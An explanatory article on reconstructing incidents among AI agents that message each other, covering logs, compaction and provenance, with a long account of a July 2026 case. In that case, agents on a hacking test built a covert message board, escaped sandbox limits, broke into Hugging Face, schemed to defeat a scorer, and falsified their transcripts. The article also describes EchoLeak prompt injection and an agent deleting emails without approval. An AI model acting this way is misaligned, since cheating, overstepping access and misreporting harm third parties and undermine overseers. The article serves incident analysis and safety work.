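# Reconstructing incidents among AI agents that write to each other: logs, provenance and replay

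## What it means to reconstruct an incident among agents that write to each other

Reconstructing an incident means finding out, after something has gone wrong, what happened and why. Investigators do this for aircraft accidents and engineers do it for computer failures. Researchers have begun to do it for AI agents, which are language-model systems that can take actions such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event that involves the use of an AI agent and directly or indirectly causes harm.

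Reconstructing an incident becomes harder when several agents share a task and pass it along in ordinary written language. The agent that does the damage may have followed a second agent's request, which was based on a third agent's report. Such groups can be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. But most of the concepts an investigator needs for a case of that size also arise in one with three agents and a few messages.

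### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model has no memory between calls and cannot carry out an action by itself. The harness, which is the program around the model, supplies both. It assembles the text for each call, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call (a request, in a fixed format, to run some function such as a web search or a database command), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next call. The loop continues until the harness stops it. The model and harness together make up the agent. Some developers call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold", but for an investigation it is more convenient to use "harness" for everything except the model, because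 a fault can occur anywhere in it.

The model input is the exact text that the harness sends for one call. It is the only information the model has apart from what it learned in training. A message from another agent is just more text in the input. Sending a message and reading it are separate events, because the receiving harness puts the message into a later input, perhaps in shortened form.

Shortening is common because models accept only a limited amount of text. When an agent's history approaches the limit, the harness typically has a model summarise the older part and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes how the company runs agents based on its Claude models, notes that the removed messages are recoverable only if the harness stored them elsewhere.

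A transcript is the stored sequence of one agent's inputs, reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a harness that records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log, from which an engineer can reconstruct a whole run. Other systems keep less. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. The transcripts were the richest source, but OpenClaw did not permanently store the full input it assembled for each model call. When the main agent delegates work to a subordinate agent, its instruction can also appear in the subordinate's transcript under the role "user", so an investigator could mistake it for something a person typed.

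### Three agents and a missing table

In an invented incident, a company has three agents looking after a database: R does research, P plans and E executes. R reports to P: "orders_old is unused. orders had no reads this week, but check the billing job first." P does other work until its history grows too long and the harness compacts it into a summary that shortens R's report to "unused: orders_old, orders". P then tells E to drop (delete) the tables R found unused, naming both. E drops both, and the billing job, which needs `orders`, fails.

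An ordinary system might keep these lines:

```
09:14:02  R        message_sent   to=P  chars=85
09:31:40  P        compaction     tokens_before=161204  tokens_after=9388
09:32:15  P        message_sent   to=E  chars=58
09:32:21  E        tool_call      DROP TABLE orders_old   ok
09:32:22  E        tool_call      DROP TABLE orders       ok
10:00:00  billing  error          table "orders" does not exist
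```

They establish that E deleted the two tables and that billing failed for want of one of them. They leave a good deal open:

- what R wrote to P, and whether it included a warning
- what the compaction removed, and which version of R's report was in P's input when P wrote to E
- whether P named the tables or E worked out the names for itself
- whether E looked at anything else before it acted
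- whether the deletion would have gone ahead if the warning had survived
- why P took the report as grounds for deleting anything.

Keeping the text of the messages would help, but it could also mislead. Someone who saw R's full report next to P's order would naturally conclude that P saw the warning and ignored it. Only P's model input shows that the harness had already cut the warning. An investigator with only the messages would therefore probably try to fix P's judgement instead of the way the harness shortens history.

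### How a message differs from a program call

When one conventional program asks another to delete a table, it calls a function with declared inputs and a declared effect. The receiving program rejects the call if the inputs have the wrong type. An investigator who has the call and the code can usually work out what the call would do. E's database commands work this way, but the effect of R's message to P depends on how P interprets it, given everything else in P's input.

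Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three ways in which such communication fails. The form of the message may discard information the reader needs, the sender may leave out relevant evidence, or the reader may misuse evidence that arrived intact. In their example of lost information, one agent knows the type of connector a customer ordered and another knows the type delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can correctly report a 50% chance of a match, but they must exchange the types themselves to find out whether the connectors match. Misuse by the reader occurred in a lookup task, where a model that had received a complete table of 1,024 entries answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when allowed more reasoning. In the database example, R sent what P needed, but the information was later lost within P's own history. An investigator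 who compared only what R sent with what P received would miss that loss.

Agents also fill gaps when they interpret a message. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes agents that choose one reading of an underspecified request and act on it without asking. In one case, an agent took an instruction to mean that it should pay overdue tickets automatically. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents may invent details that an ambiguous message lacks, or even read a prohibition as an order. An agent could make a similar mistake with the word "unused", assuming that nobody will miss something because nobody has read it lately.

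Qualifications in a message are especially likely to be lost. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through chains of 100 model calls, each instructed to share the important parts with the next agent. Of the 26 details they tracked, about nine survived on average. The name of the city survived in every chain, but hedges had a half-life of one step. Most agent systems would use far fewer relays, but with a half-life that short, much of the loss happens at the first handover. In a separate test, hedged texts became more assertive and very assertive texts became less so.

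*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) offers an explanation: agents hand over a decision without the uncertainty behind it, so different states of belief can produce the same message. The summary in P's history has this defect, because it puts the same label on two tables for which R had quite different evidence.

Compaction also introduces bias, because summaries lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that about 81% survived the next summary. But the summaries dropped limits on what the agent should leave alone 36.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and limits are needed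 only to continue it correctly. The losses also accumulate, since each new summary starts from the last one. On a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary lacked about one rule on average and the tenth lacked about two. All these constraints came from users or the task itself. The study did not test warnings from other agents, which might be lost more often.

Finally, a message can be both information and instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database engine can treat a value strictly as data, so that nothing in it runs as a command, but a language model has no such division because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He is concerned with attackers, who might hide an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will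 read, but the missing division also matters when nobody is attacking. R's report contained two findings and a request to check the billing job, addressed to nobody in particular. Compaction turned the report into a list, and P turned the list into targets. An investigator therefore cannot sort messages into reports and commands by their wording alone, and has to look at what the reader did with them.

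### Four questions and the evidence they take

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the investigator's task as reconstructing what a system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. Within that task, Gruber and Hilgert distinguish the factual record of an agent's actions from attribution, which they call interpretive because it recovers no new traces and reasons about how the known ones relate. With several agents, it helps to split the task further into four questions: what happened, in what order and under whose influence it happened, what caused it, and for what reasons the agents acted.

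Records of tool calls and their results, together with the state of the affected system, can show what happened, meaning which actions the agents took and what effects those actions had. For the missing table, the six log lines are nearly enough to establish this.

Timestamps on those lines also give the order of events, if the clocks agree. To establish influence, the investigator must also know what text was in each agent's input when it acted and where that text came from. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty in assigning responsibility for failures, because logs often record the surface of an interaction without the underlying flow of information. R's report came before P's order, but P's input contained the summary rather than the report. Even a message that was in the input may not have affected what the agent did.

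Even a detailed record of a single run is not enough to show whether a step made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore looks for the responsible step by intervention, running a step again and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why one transcript may not be enough to explain an incident. An agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had lost the condition in 28 of those 30 sessions and kept it in the other two. It had also lost the condition in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing. These counts show only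 a correlation, since summaries that lose the condition may also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues got better evidence by restating the condition after compaction, with the same summaries and the same mailbox, which reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Even so, a reader with the transcript of only one of the 28 sessions could see that the condition was missing but not whether its absence had mattered in that session.

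Investigators usually have more than one cause to look for. Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into system factors (such as training and harness code), contextual factors (such as the task and the available tools), and cognitive errors (observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, understands it, decides or acts). In this scheme, the compaction that lost R's warning is a system factor, and E's ability to delete a live table without approval is a contextual one. Which factors an investigator can test depends on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Poisoned training data or a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store could explain this. The firm using the assistant can inspect the document store, but it needs the model's provider to examine the training data.

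The reasons for an action are even harder to establish, because one causal finding can fit several reasons. Suppose reruns showed that P would have spared `orders` if R's warning had survived. P might have spared it because the warning suggested that billing still used the table. Or P might follow any instruction to check something first. Both explanations fit the reruns, but they predict different behaviour if the next warning is worded differently.

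The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, is obvious evidence but often incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that some model providers return only a summary of it. Ezell and colleagues caution that even explicit reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action. Because a model's choices also vary from run to run, Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs would not guarantee a unique explanation.

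Investigators will often look at an agent's stated reasons early, because reading a transcript is much quicker than running an experiment. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses. But a stated reason explains an action only if the action depended on it, and testing whether it did requires the same kind of evidence as testing any other causal claim.

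## The message-board incident of July 2026 and its three investigations

Three separate investigations have tried to reconstruct the message-board incident of July 2026. Hugging Face worked from its own logs. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know at first that its agents had attacked anyone. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated what the agents had been doing and why. The accounts are fairly consistent about what happened, but less so about what the agents were trying to achieve.

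### From shared notes to an attack

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no internet access. The agents installed software from a shared internal server called Artifactory, which keeps copies of software packages. They all used the same login, so one agent could read what another had left on the server.

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dates the first message to May 12. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. It is less clear when agents first wrote anything to the server. OpenAI's narrative starts on May 8, with a file that an agent wrote during a failed attempt to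 reach the internet, but the report's table of events lists an agent writing a file on April 20. Neither file seems to have been a message.

By late June, agents were also using the server while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each ExploitGym task gives the agent a vulnerability in a program, which it must use to break in and retrieve a secret string called the flag. On June 26, agents working on these tasks gained administrator access to Artifactory. Heavy agent traffic brought the server down late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, started a fresh one on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

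On July 8 agents were exchanging messages again, this time by writing them into folder names. OpenAI puts the first such entry at 16:01 UTC. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood, puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. Both times are probably right, because OpenAI seems to have dated the first folder and the researchers the first message. The agent that sent the 23:00 message had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had made some as tests before it thought of using one to ask for help.

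On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. At about 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's server clusters.

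At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Traffic on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents downloaded four private code repositories early on July 13, shortly before Hugging Face locked them out. OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. The company connected the two cases on July 20 and made the incident public the next day.

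### Hugging Face's log of actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts, then reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff used AI agents to analyze the log. The commercial models the company tried first refused to process it because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. Within hours, rather than the usual days, the company had a timeline and a map of the credentials the attackers had touched.

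Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the log, covers 17,613 actions from the early hours of July 9 to July 13. The company grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The log starts in a third party's sandbox, so it does not include the start of the message board or the tasks that OpenAI had given the agents. It also contains none of the agents' reasoning.

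Hugging Face correctly concluded that autonomous agents had driven the whole intrusion and that their harness looked like one built for security research. It could not identify the model, but it considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model with no restrictions. Most of the agents actually ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards switched off.

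The disclosure also describes separating "genuine impact from decoy activity". Some of the actions may have been decoys, but in a log of this kind, an action that leads nowhere could also be a failed attempt by one of several hundred agents. The agents' reasoning would help to distinguish the two, but Hugging Face did not have it.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Even after the alert of July 19, nothing suggested that the two cases were connected. OpenAI's responders stopped the ExploitGym runs and traced a stolen key to an account on an outside storage platform, which the technical report calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store files and stage attacks.

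Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, they learned that the company had already replaced two of these credentials in response to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery about the credentials his favourite detail of the story.

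Together, these three pieces of evidence make coincidence unlikely, but they differ in strength. The stolen credential is the weakest, because more than one intruder can steal the same credential, and OpenAI treats the match as showing only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account is better evidence, although agents had found its login in a public archive, where others could have found it too. The hostname belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research, so it tied the intrusion to OpenAI much more directly.

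Once OpenAI knew which agents to examine, it could look much further back than Hugging Face could. It reviewed reasoning from millions of earlier model runs and traced the improvised messages to training runs in May, two months before the attack. It also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

### The signals that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this at the time. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI's report mentions no response.

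The response to the June 27 alert is harder to explain. A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program probes many network addresses to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They had identified the main elements of the later incident, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Perhaps a port sweep did not look alarming in a test in which agents are meant to hack systems.

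A week later the same server went down. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server, and they treated the outage as a security incident. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet realise that there was a message board, or why communication between agents mattered. Either the June 27 finding had not reached them or its importance had not been conveyed. The repairs closed the route to administrator access and removed the shared login from new runs, but agents could still create folders on the new server. Two days after it came up, some of them were using folders to send messages.

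OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But the June alert had already reached people who understood what was happening, and they let the run continue. The more relevant change is probably that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

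### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation began on the evening of July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They made three visits totaling six days because the data they first received was not enough.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
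| July 29–31 | about 80, later about 285 | about 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | about 285 | 1.2 million | types of message and attitudes to ethical limits clearer; sophistication of the coordination still unclear |
| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | main projects and coordinators identified |

There are so many entries because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Put back together, the entries came to the about 70,000 messages and files mentioned earlier. The transcripts were harder to deal with because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

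OpenAI's method of choosing transcripts mattered as much as their number. It had assembled the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities used. This was a sensible way to investigate a break-in, but it favoured agents at the moments when they were breaking in. The researchers suspected that they were missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board's location. This included agents whether or not they had attacked anything.

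With the larger set, the attack looked less like the agents' main purpose. Wijk and colleagues could follow several long projects that had started before it, all aimed at getting a passing score on tasks the agents could not solve properly. In their view, these projects made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack began, and the attack grew out of one of them. They also first learned on this visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

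The researchers, working from a partial record, at first misread the word PHASEONE, which appeared often in both the messages and the agents' reasoning. It was a name, but they took it for a phase in one of the large projects, a natural reading when the surrounding messages were full of assignments and status reports. They discovered the mistake on their third visit. Agents often named themselves after their tasks, and the agent that started the main board, whose task was to break into a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived, took a similar name and said it had a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second began assigning work to others.

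When the other agents referred to PHASEONE, they usually meant this second agent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. On the first reading, then, they saw a project with phases but overlooked one of its most important coordinators. The problem was that they lacked most of the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read the messages, although the full text of the messages had been available since the end of the first visit. Until the third visit, they were not sure that each name on the board belonged to one particular agent.

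### What the agents were looking for

The agents were working on a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with running it. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, and tried to steal it. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think that most of them were mainly looking for clues about how the test would score them.

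The researchers had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of July 11, and label every motive that appeared in the reasoning. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer (the program that decides whether an agent has passed), 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. The labels overlap, so the counts of 97 and 89 do little to show which motive was stronger. When the labeling agents had to pick one main motive for each transcript, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

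The order of events provides a better argument for their view. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task without breaking into the target. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way. A stolen solution would have been of limited use to them. They were worried about a scorer, because they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that one would go through their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so that they could get past it.

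They were wrong about this. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Much of the effort that led to the attack on Hugging Face therefore went into overcoming a check that did not exist.

None of this could have come from Hugging Face's log. The files that agents took there included private data from CyberGym, a closely related test, which could have attracted them for its solutions or for what it revealed about scoring. Not every agent had a definite plan. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that other agents' records might contain new ideas even if all those agents had failed. On balance, the researchers' account of the motive seems more convincing than OpenAI's as a description of what most agents were mainly after, though some were probably looking for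 solutions as well.

### Who set the terms

Outsiders asked about motives from the start. One of the questions in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on July 24, was how the system had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Five days later it agreed with METR and Redwood on the terms of an independent investigation.

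OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from June 26 to July 13. They agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The topics left out of scope included how the behaviour had arisen in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Their private version included over 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

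An obvious criticism is that a company should not have this much control over an investigation of itself, and Wijk and colleagues partly accept it. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and point out that OpenAI answered their questions, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. They state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

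That is a reasonable reply on the redactions, provided one trusts the researchers' judgement of what was important. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts that overturned earlier drafts, which a company trying to steer the result would be unlikely to do. The limits on scope are a more serious problem. The researchers saw only one transcript from before July 6, so readers depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of the first boards. The same is true of the June 27 alert. It falls within the agreed dates, but the researchers had no mandate to assess OpenAI's response to it. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, and checking its claims was also out of scope.

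They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and, by its own account, closed it to its own researchers. That is understandable, since the model had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could put the model back in an agent's position on the morning of July 11, remove one message, and see whether it would still have joined the attack.

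## What the record must contain

A record is sufficient for a question if every course of events that fits the record gives the same answer, so an investigator doesn't have to guess. The six log lines from the invented incident are enough to establish which tables E deleted, because they include both commands and their results. They are not enough to establish whether P had seen R's warning, because they fit both a run in which P's harness cut the warning and one in which P read it and went ahead anyway.

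A company that only wants to restore the table needs to log much less than one that wants to know which part of its system to repair. But engineers have to decide what to log before anyone knows what questions an incident will raise.

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the information needed to test each one. This information falls into three groups: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. An incident report would contain only part of it, such as redacted logs and the exact model version. Developers would keep the rest, including the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and give it to investigators on request.

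Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Text hidden in an email could make the assistant disclose private data. The public advisories establish this, but they don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, the researchers would want the email as the assistant took it in, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. They had only public information, so they could use the case to illustrate their list but not to test it.

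### Nine fields

For incidents among agents that write to each other, most of what an investigator needs falls into nine fields.

| Field | What an investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model input | what information the agent had when it acted |
| Model version and settings | whether two incidents involve the same model, and what to run in a test |
| Output and available reasoning | what the model proposed before the harness acted on it |
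| Tool calls and results | whether an action succeeded, and what the agent learned from it |
| Memory reads and writes | whether the agent relied on something from an earlier session |
| Compaction steps | what the harness removed from the history, and what it put there instead |
| Sender and recipient | which agent wrote a message, and which agents read it |
| Permissions | whether anyone had authorised the action, and who |
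| Harness version | which code assembled the input and ran the tool calls |

Several of these fields matter partly because they help rebuild the model input. An investigator could in principle reassemble it from the transcript, memory files, tool descriptions and harness code, but one missing piece can spoil the result. Saving the input itself is much safer. Few systems do so, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the input among the most short-lived evidence in an AI system.

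A model's name does not always identify which version ran, because providers can update a model without telling their customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such updates can prevent an outsider from reproducing an incident. Reproducing one also depends on the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much its choice of words varies between runs.

The harness can block, alter or hide part of what a model returns, so the record should keep the model's original output. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the text the model marked as final, although the transcript also holds its reasoning and tool calls. An investigator who overlooked this could blame the user for ignoring something that never appeared on the screen.

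Tool results show whether an action succeeded or failed. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the state of the tool before and after the agent used it. For example, a browser agent's screenshots may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. An agent can also act on a note in memory that another agent wrote weeks ago and a third has since changed, so the record must contain the version the agent read.

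Names don't reliably identify senders, as the confusion over PHASEONE showed, and neither does a shared login like the one on the earlier boards. A board also has no fixed recipients, so an investigator needs a record of every agent that read a message to know whom it reached.

Permission is easy to confuse with access, because a stolen token produces the same successful login as one used by its owner. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how the agent obtained its access, whether from the user, from the developer or by opening its own account.

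The record must include the harness version because it affects how to read everything else. If the instruction for writing summaries changed after the incident, the current code might produce a different summary from the same history.

### The missing evidence in the three-agent case

The existing log has a line for P's compaction, but it gives only the sizes. P's history shrank from 161,204 tokens to 9,388, so about 94% of it disappeared, and the log contains none of the text from before or after. Suppose the harness had also kept the following:

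```
09:31:40  P  compaction
   replaced     history items 1-212 (item 87: R's message of 09:14:02, in full)
   instruction  "Summarise the work so far so that you can continue."
   summary      "... unused: orders_old, orders ..."
```

09:32:15  P  model_call
   input        system instructions + summary of 09:31:40 + items 213-215
   output       to E: "Please drop the tables R found unused: orders_old, orders."
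```

The second entry, with the full text of its input, shows that P did not have the warning when it wrote to E, but not where the warning was lost. The harness might, for example, have shortened R's message on delivery. The first entry rules this out, because the history that the summary replaced contained the whole message.

Compaction is a model call, because a model writes the summary, so the harness should log its input, instruction, model version and output as it would for any other call. Developers who think of compaction as housekeeping may forget to do this. In this incident, the log would then omit the one call in which the warning disappeared.

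### Finding failures with and without the inputs

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much inputs help in finding the source of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems: one that assembles a new team of agents for each task, one with a fixed team under a coordinator, and one with a single programming agent. A program between each harness and its model saved every request and reply. Experts then marked the agent or component responsible for each failure and the step at which it occurred, though how to define that step is a separate problem.

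An AI tool tried to find the same agent and step using the trace, the linked records of the whole task. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the trace missing. The system description in the table covers the agents' roles, prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

| What the tool could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without the system description | 57% | 23% |
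| Trace without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The inputs made the most difference in finding the step. Chen and colleagues report a relative improvement of 76% between the last row and the first, or 13 percentage points.

Even with full traces, the tool found the right step less than a third of the time. The traces may still have been sufficient in the other cases, because an investigator can miss an answer that the record contains. The tool also had the correct answer to each task, which real investigators may lack. Without those answers, its accuracy with full traces fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step.

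Their review of Who&When, an older collection of 184 failed runs that kept only the agents' outputs, tests sufficiency more directly. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure. Some outputs included reasoning, but this did not make up for the missing inputs. Without the inputs, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent reasoned badly or never received the information it needed, which is the difficulty with P.

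All three systems in the study let only one component act at a time. Hundreds of agents reading and writing at once would probably be harder to follow, even with equally complete records.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert ran an ordinary OpenClaw installation, without special logging, in a virtual machine. They copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

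OpenClaw does fairly well on actions when judged against the nine fields. Its transcripts link each tool call to its result through a shared identifier, and record when the model changes during a session and where compaction occurred. Old copies of the configuration file help to work out which settings were probably in force on a given day. When a message arrives through Telegram, the transcript also keeps the sender's user ID.

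OpenClaw does not always record what information was available to the model. It inserts files from its memory into the model's input, but its list of the inserted files can be missing or show only the latest state. If the agent changed a memory file itself, the transcript may contain enough to rebuild the earlier version, but it has no trace of changes the user made in a text editor.

The tools available to an agent are similarly hard to establish. Gruber and Hilgert found lists of them in OpenClaw's runtime logs, but the lists did not include the session they belonged to, so the researchers had to match them to sessions by time. OpenClaw also deletes those logs after 24 hours.

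These gaps matter because small differences in the input can change what the agent does. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes scheduled a job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks, depending on the context it had assembled. An investigator who found the edited file could see what the agent did, but would need the context to explain why it had not scheduled a job instead.

OpenClaw is also mainly a single agent that can delegate work. For comparison, Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. In that study, Walker and colleagues found no permanent log of messages between agents and no structured log of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert say this was partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging, and partly because the study had not treated reasoning and structured action records as evidence to look for.

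### What monitoring tools record by default

Many companies monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one timed unit of work, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span stores its details in named fields called attributes.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a model-call span to include the type of operation and the provider. The span should also include the requested model if that is known. The standard recommends adding the model that replied, the temperature, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. The text of the instructions, inputs and outputs is optional, as are the arguments and results of tool calls.

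Under the standard, tools should not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because such text is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space. But leaving it out severely limits an investigation. In the database example, default settings would record that P called a model and that E used its database tool twice, but not the `DROP TABLE` commands, which are in the tool's arguments. The company would know less than it does from the six log lines, unless the database kept its own log.

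With the optional fields switched on, the record must list the input messages in the order the model received them, which comes close to the exact model input. However, a tool may let users filter or shorten the messages. For production systems with a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span, but the page doesn't yet define a common format for these references.

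The page's standard operations also don't cover compaction, though they include calling a model, running a tool, invoking an agent and retrieving documents. A developer could log a compaction as an ordinary model call, but would have to add a custom attribute to show that the reply had replaced part of an agent's history.

OpenTelemetry still labels its AI conventions "Development", including those in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They have since moved to a separate repository, according to the notice in *Generative AI semantic conventions*. The AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry found in August 2026 that the new repository had the same status and no official release. Existing tools are also supposed to keep using the old version of the conventions unless the user chooses the new one. An investigator who collects records from several systems may therefore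 find the same information under different names.

### Following a task from one agent to another

Records from different agents are easier to combine if they share an identifier. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, a web standard. Its main field, `traceparent`, holds one identifier for the whole trace and another for the span that made the request. If P's harness sent this field with the order to E, and E's harness stored it, an investigator could link the deletion to the call in which P asked for it.

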